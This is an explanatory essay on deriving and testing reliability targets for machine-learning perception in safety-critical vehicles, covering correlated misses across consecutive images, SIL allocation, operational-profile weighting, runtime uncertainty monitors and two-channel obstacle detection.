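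Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so the number of tests it gives is higher than necessary. About 7,000 images would be enough with a normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative.

The derivation leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If false alarms didn't matter, the system could confirm a sign after a single detection, and a model that missed 49% of images would meet the target.

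### Twelve images of the same sign

Step 2 assumes that the model's misses on the 12 images are independent. But the images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds, so glare or dirt that hides it in the first image will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the model misses 1% of signs in all 12 images, and for the other signs it misses each image independently with probability 9.1%. The average miss rate per image is still 0.1, so the model meets the requirement. But it misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the target.

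The same per-image miss rate is compatible with very different results:

| How the misses are distributed | Misses per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with one or two for every sign | 0.1 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, other misses independent | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Seven for some signs, none for the rest | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Testing single images would not reveal the problem in the third row, because the signs that the model always misses add at most 0.01 to the per-image rate, less than the tolerance of 0.012. If the model misses other signs independently at a rate of 0.1, it can meet the target only if the signs it always misses make up no more than about one in 6,700.

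The same difficulty arises with cars. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, describes a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and makes a dangerous left turn. The hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but the model processes one frame at a time. The safety case therefore needs a "linking expression" that gives an upper limit on the probability of the sequence, given the probabilities of single-frame errors. The expression can differ between operating conditions. Pai's formula in step 2 is such an expression, but it is valid only if the misses are independent.

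*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle. Collisions became less common as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. A requirement on the longest gap may therefore be more useful than one on the average miss rate.

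### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. He says developers must test the finished model on realistic, dependent images and check that it meets the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for whole signs. A developer who does so with enough signs will find that the model in the third row fails.

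His other argument is less convincing. He says the ideal model is always right, the worst is always wrong, and random behavior lies in between, so requirements derived from random behavior are the "tolerable worst-case". But random behavior isn't the worst that a miss rate of 0.1 permits, since the last two rows of the table are both worse. The per-image requirement therefore doesn't guarantee the target, although Pai says it does "by construction". To guarantee the target however the misses cluster, the miss rate per image would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/12, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

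Testing whole approaches to a sign would be simpler. The 26,393 images have to be independent, so each should come from a different approach, and a team that has filmed that many approaches can also keep all 12 images from each. By the formula for failure-free tests, 14,978 approaches without a missed sign show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target, however the images depend on each other. But a good model can fail this test. At a true rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it has only a 47% chance of passing, so the team would probably plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

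The approaches must still be independent of one another, unlike 100 videos of one sign on a sunny afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the harm from wrongly assuming independence depends on the software's true reliability, the order of successes and failures in the tests, and the kind of dependence.

### Other ways to derive a target

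*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the failure rate allowed for a whole automated vehicle. A missed object causes a failure only if the traffic situation is dangerous at that moment. The model divides driving into three speed ranges:

| | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 0.234 | 0.640 | 0.126 |
| Probability of a potentially dangerous situation | 0.308 | 0.176 | 0.115 |

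Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.20, so about one severe perception error in five could cause a vehicle failure. The allowed rate of severe perception errors is therefore five times the allowed rate of vehicle failures. This assumes that misses are equally common at every speed, which may not hold entirely in practice, according to the paper. It also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. A detector that has trouble with crowded crossings would violate that assumption.

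Braband and Schäbe, who treat a model's errors as random failures, show how to reserve part of the target for statistical uncertainty. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 10% of demands. They allocate half of that to the hardware and half to the model. They then split the model's 5% equally, with 2.5% for its errors and 2.5% for the chance that the data used to estimate its error rate were misleadingly good. With the same split, the model in a SIL 4 function could make an error on at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of demands.

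Some studies assume an error rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) sets the probability of perception failure at 10⁻³ in some simulations and 10⁻⁴ in others, and finds visibly more accidents at the higher value. A developer can use such simulations to estimate how much a better detector would help, but not to check whether any existing detector achieves the assumed rate.

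### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Ordinary test accuracy gives each test image equal weight. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with local robustness, which is how well a model copes with slight changes to an input:

1. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct answers, so every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
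2. They estimate from collected data the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls in cell i.
3. They try random inputs from each cell and record the share λᵢ that the model gets wrong.
4. They add up Opᵢλᵢ over all cells to get the probability of an error on the next input.

Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model has to sort points on a square into classes. With 62,500 cells, the results were:

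| Measure | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.80% |
| Average over cells, all weighted equally | 0.30% |
| Average over cells, weighted by use | 0.49% |

Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use raises the average error rate across cells, because the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between classes, where inputs are also common.

The difference from the test set is harder to accept. The method assumes that the collected data represent real use. If the test set does too, its error rate estimates the same quantity, yet it is nearly four times higher than the cell average. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell average to the model's robustness. Another possible reason is that most cells contain no collected data, so they have no known correct answer. For these cells, the method takes the majority of the model's own answers as correct. If the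 model gets an entire cell wrong, as it would with a sign that it misses in every image, the estimate counts that cell as right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the majority answer is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it performs very badly.

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. The 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound is correct if the 0.000004 listed as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the same formula gives a bound of 0.88%.

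Images make the method harder to apply. In one case study, Dong and colleagues used images from an underwater robot. Each image contained 196,608 values, so they compressed it to eight numbers and checked only a random sample of cells. In another case study, a wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Training its model on deliberately disturbed images made the model more robust but lowered its average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such training can make a model less reliable overall, so a model should not be judged by robustness alone. The method also treats successive inputs as independent, so it does not solve the problem of the 12 images.

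### Estimating errors while the model runs

A developer can also try to recognise unreliable outputs while the model is in use. Many models give a confidence score with each answer. If a detector were right in 90% of the cases where it reported 90% confidence, the car could slow down whenever the score dropped. But Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, warn that changes in the surroundings can lead a model to give wrong answers high scores and right answers low ones.

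The monitor developed by Salvi and colleagues learns from the conditions in which a detector has made mistakes. It groups images by properties such as weather, type of street, time of day and contrast, and calculates the share of errors in each group. One group might centre on a clear day in a city street with a contrast of 0.67. An engineer can read the resulting rules and exclude conditions in which the detector does badly. In use, the monitor predicts whether the detector can be trusted in the current conditions. Salvi and colleagues report that, on the recorded driving data they tested, it improved safety more than other recent monitors while still letting the car carry out its task.

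They add a margin to each group's error rate because the group is only a sample. For eight errors in 400 images, the rate is 2% and the 95% margin is 1.4 percentage points. But their formula gives a margin of zero for any group without errors, however small the group. If the detector made no errors in 20 snowy images, the formula would put its error rate in snow at zero. The failure-free formula gives a 95% upper bound of 14%, which is a much more sensible basis for deciding whether to drive in snow.

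SafeML, the monitor that Arshadizadeh and colleagues use in their simulated convoy, measures how far an image's pixel values would have to shift to match those of the training images for the class that the model predicts. A Bayesian network combines the result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network gives probabilities for six states, three of which are shown here:

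| SafeML warning | Speed | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within the detected limit | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| No | Above the detected limit | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Yes | Within the detected limit | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Yes | Above the detected limit | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

When there is a warning, "critical model failure" becomes the most likely state, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. This helps when the model misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, because a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h would otherwise appear to be within the limit.

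The probabilities are not measured failure rates, though. The 0.54 comes from the network's probability tables, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't explain how they set those tables. Their comparison also covers only ten cases, far too few to estimate how often the monitor misses an error or slows the convoy unnecessarily. SafeML gave a warning in eight of them, including two in which the model had read the sign correctly.

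### What an average leaves out

A model can meet an average target and still be useless in rare conditions. Suppose the runway-sign detector never works in sandstorms, which affect one approach in 10,000. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the probability of missing a sign, only half of Pai's target, but no aircraft that taxis in a sandstorm gets the alert. A random sample of 14,978 approaches would contain only one or two in sandstorms. If the developers want the detector to work in those conditions, they need a separate target and enough sandstorm tests to check it.

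All the aircraft also use the same detector. If it always misses a particular sign, and 200 aircraft pass that sign every day, one airport will have 200 missed alerts a day. An average over all airports could hide this. The manufacturer should therefore record which signs the detector misses, as well as the number of misses.

Because the inputs can drift after release, Pai asks developers to describe the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) and to consider how long those conditions will stay stable. If an airport replaces its painted signs with illuminated ones, the old test results may no longer apply there.

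The team can reuse its test images to measure a retrained model's error rate, but each reuse makes a lucky result more likely. By Pai's formula, comparing ten finished versions at once with the same tolerance and overall confidence takes about 34,400 images, instead of 26,393 for one. Even the larger number isn't enough if the developers use the test errors to improve the next version, because the test images have then become part of the training process. The team also needs to recheck any monitor that has learned the old model's mistakes.

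### A second channel and joint failure

Braband and Schäbe suggest avoiding most of these difficulties with a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and can block it. Only the conventional system then has to meet the required SIL. This works well for the vessel, where a separate unit can compare the pressure with 10 bar. It is harder for a pedestrian detector because there is no simple rule for recognising a person. But a radar can make the car brake for anything solid in its path without recognising people.

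Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, design such an arrangement for driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the system treats the track as blocked. The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. They conclude that three of these two-channel modules together could meet the target even if they use only cameras.

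To look for kinds of obstacle that the neural network can't detect, testers divide the images it classifies as obstacles into groups. They then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every group has come up at least once. With 100 equally common groups, this would take about 520 draws on average. If a substantial number of the drawn images fit no group, the network has a gap, and the developers retrain it. Testers can't find a gap this way if the database has no images of that kind of obstacle, such as fallen trees.

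The calculation also depends on two strong assumptions. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that no ordinary programming faults remain, because the developers must work to SIL 4, though rigorous development does not guarantee this. They also assume that the channels fail independently, and they propose a statistical test for this. Two channels that both use cameras, for example, could easily miss the same dark object in fog.

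Testing the second channel on the obstacles that the first one misses shows whether their failures are independent. Suppose the neural network misses 1% of obstacles and the conventional channel misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.05% of obstacles will be missed by both. In a test with 30,000 obstacles, the network misses about 300, and the conventional channel should miss about 15 of those. If it misses 90, the joint miss rate is 0.3%, six times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

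This becomes difficult when both channels are good. If the network misses one obstacle in 10,000, the same test provides only about three cases, and the conventional channel may well detect all three even if the two channels are strongly dependent. Finding no dependence is therefore very weak evidence of independence. The developers would do better to look for obstacles that the network misses, for example in fog or at night, and test the conventional channel on them. This would show whether the channels share a weakness, though it would not give an average rate for normal use.

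Joint failure also matters for Pai's runway signs, where the other channel is the pilot. The lenient limit of 10⁻³ per hour applies because a pilot who misses the alert can still see the sign. In thick fog the camera and the pilot may both miss the sign, so the developers need to know how often the model detects signs in conditions where pilots miss them.
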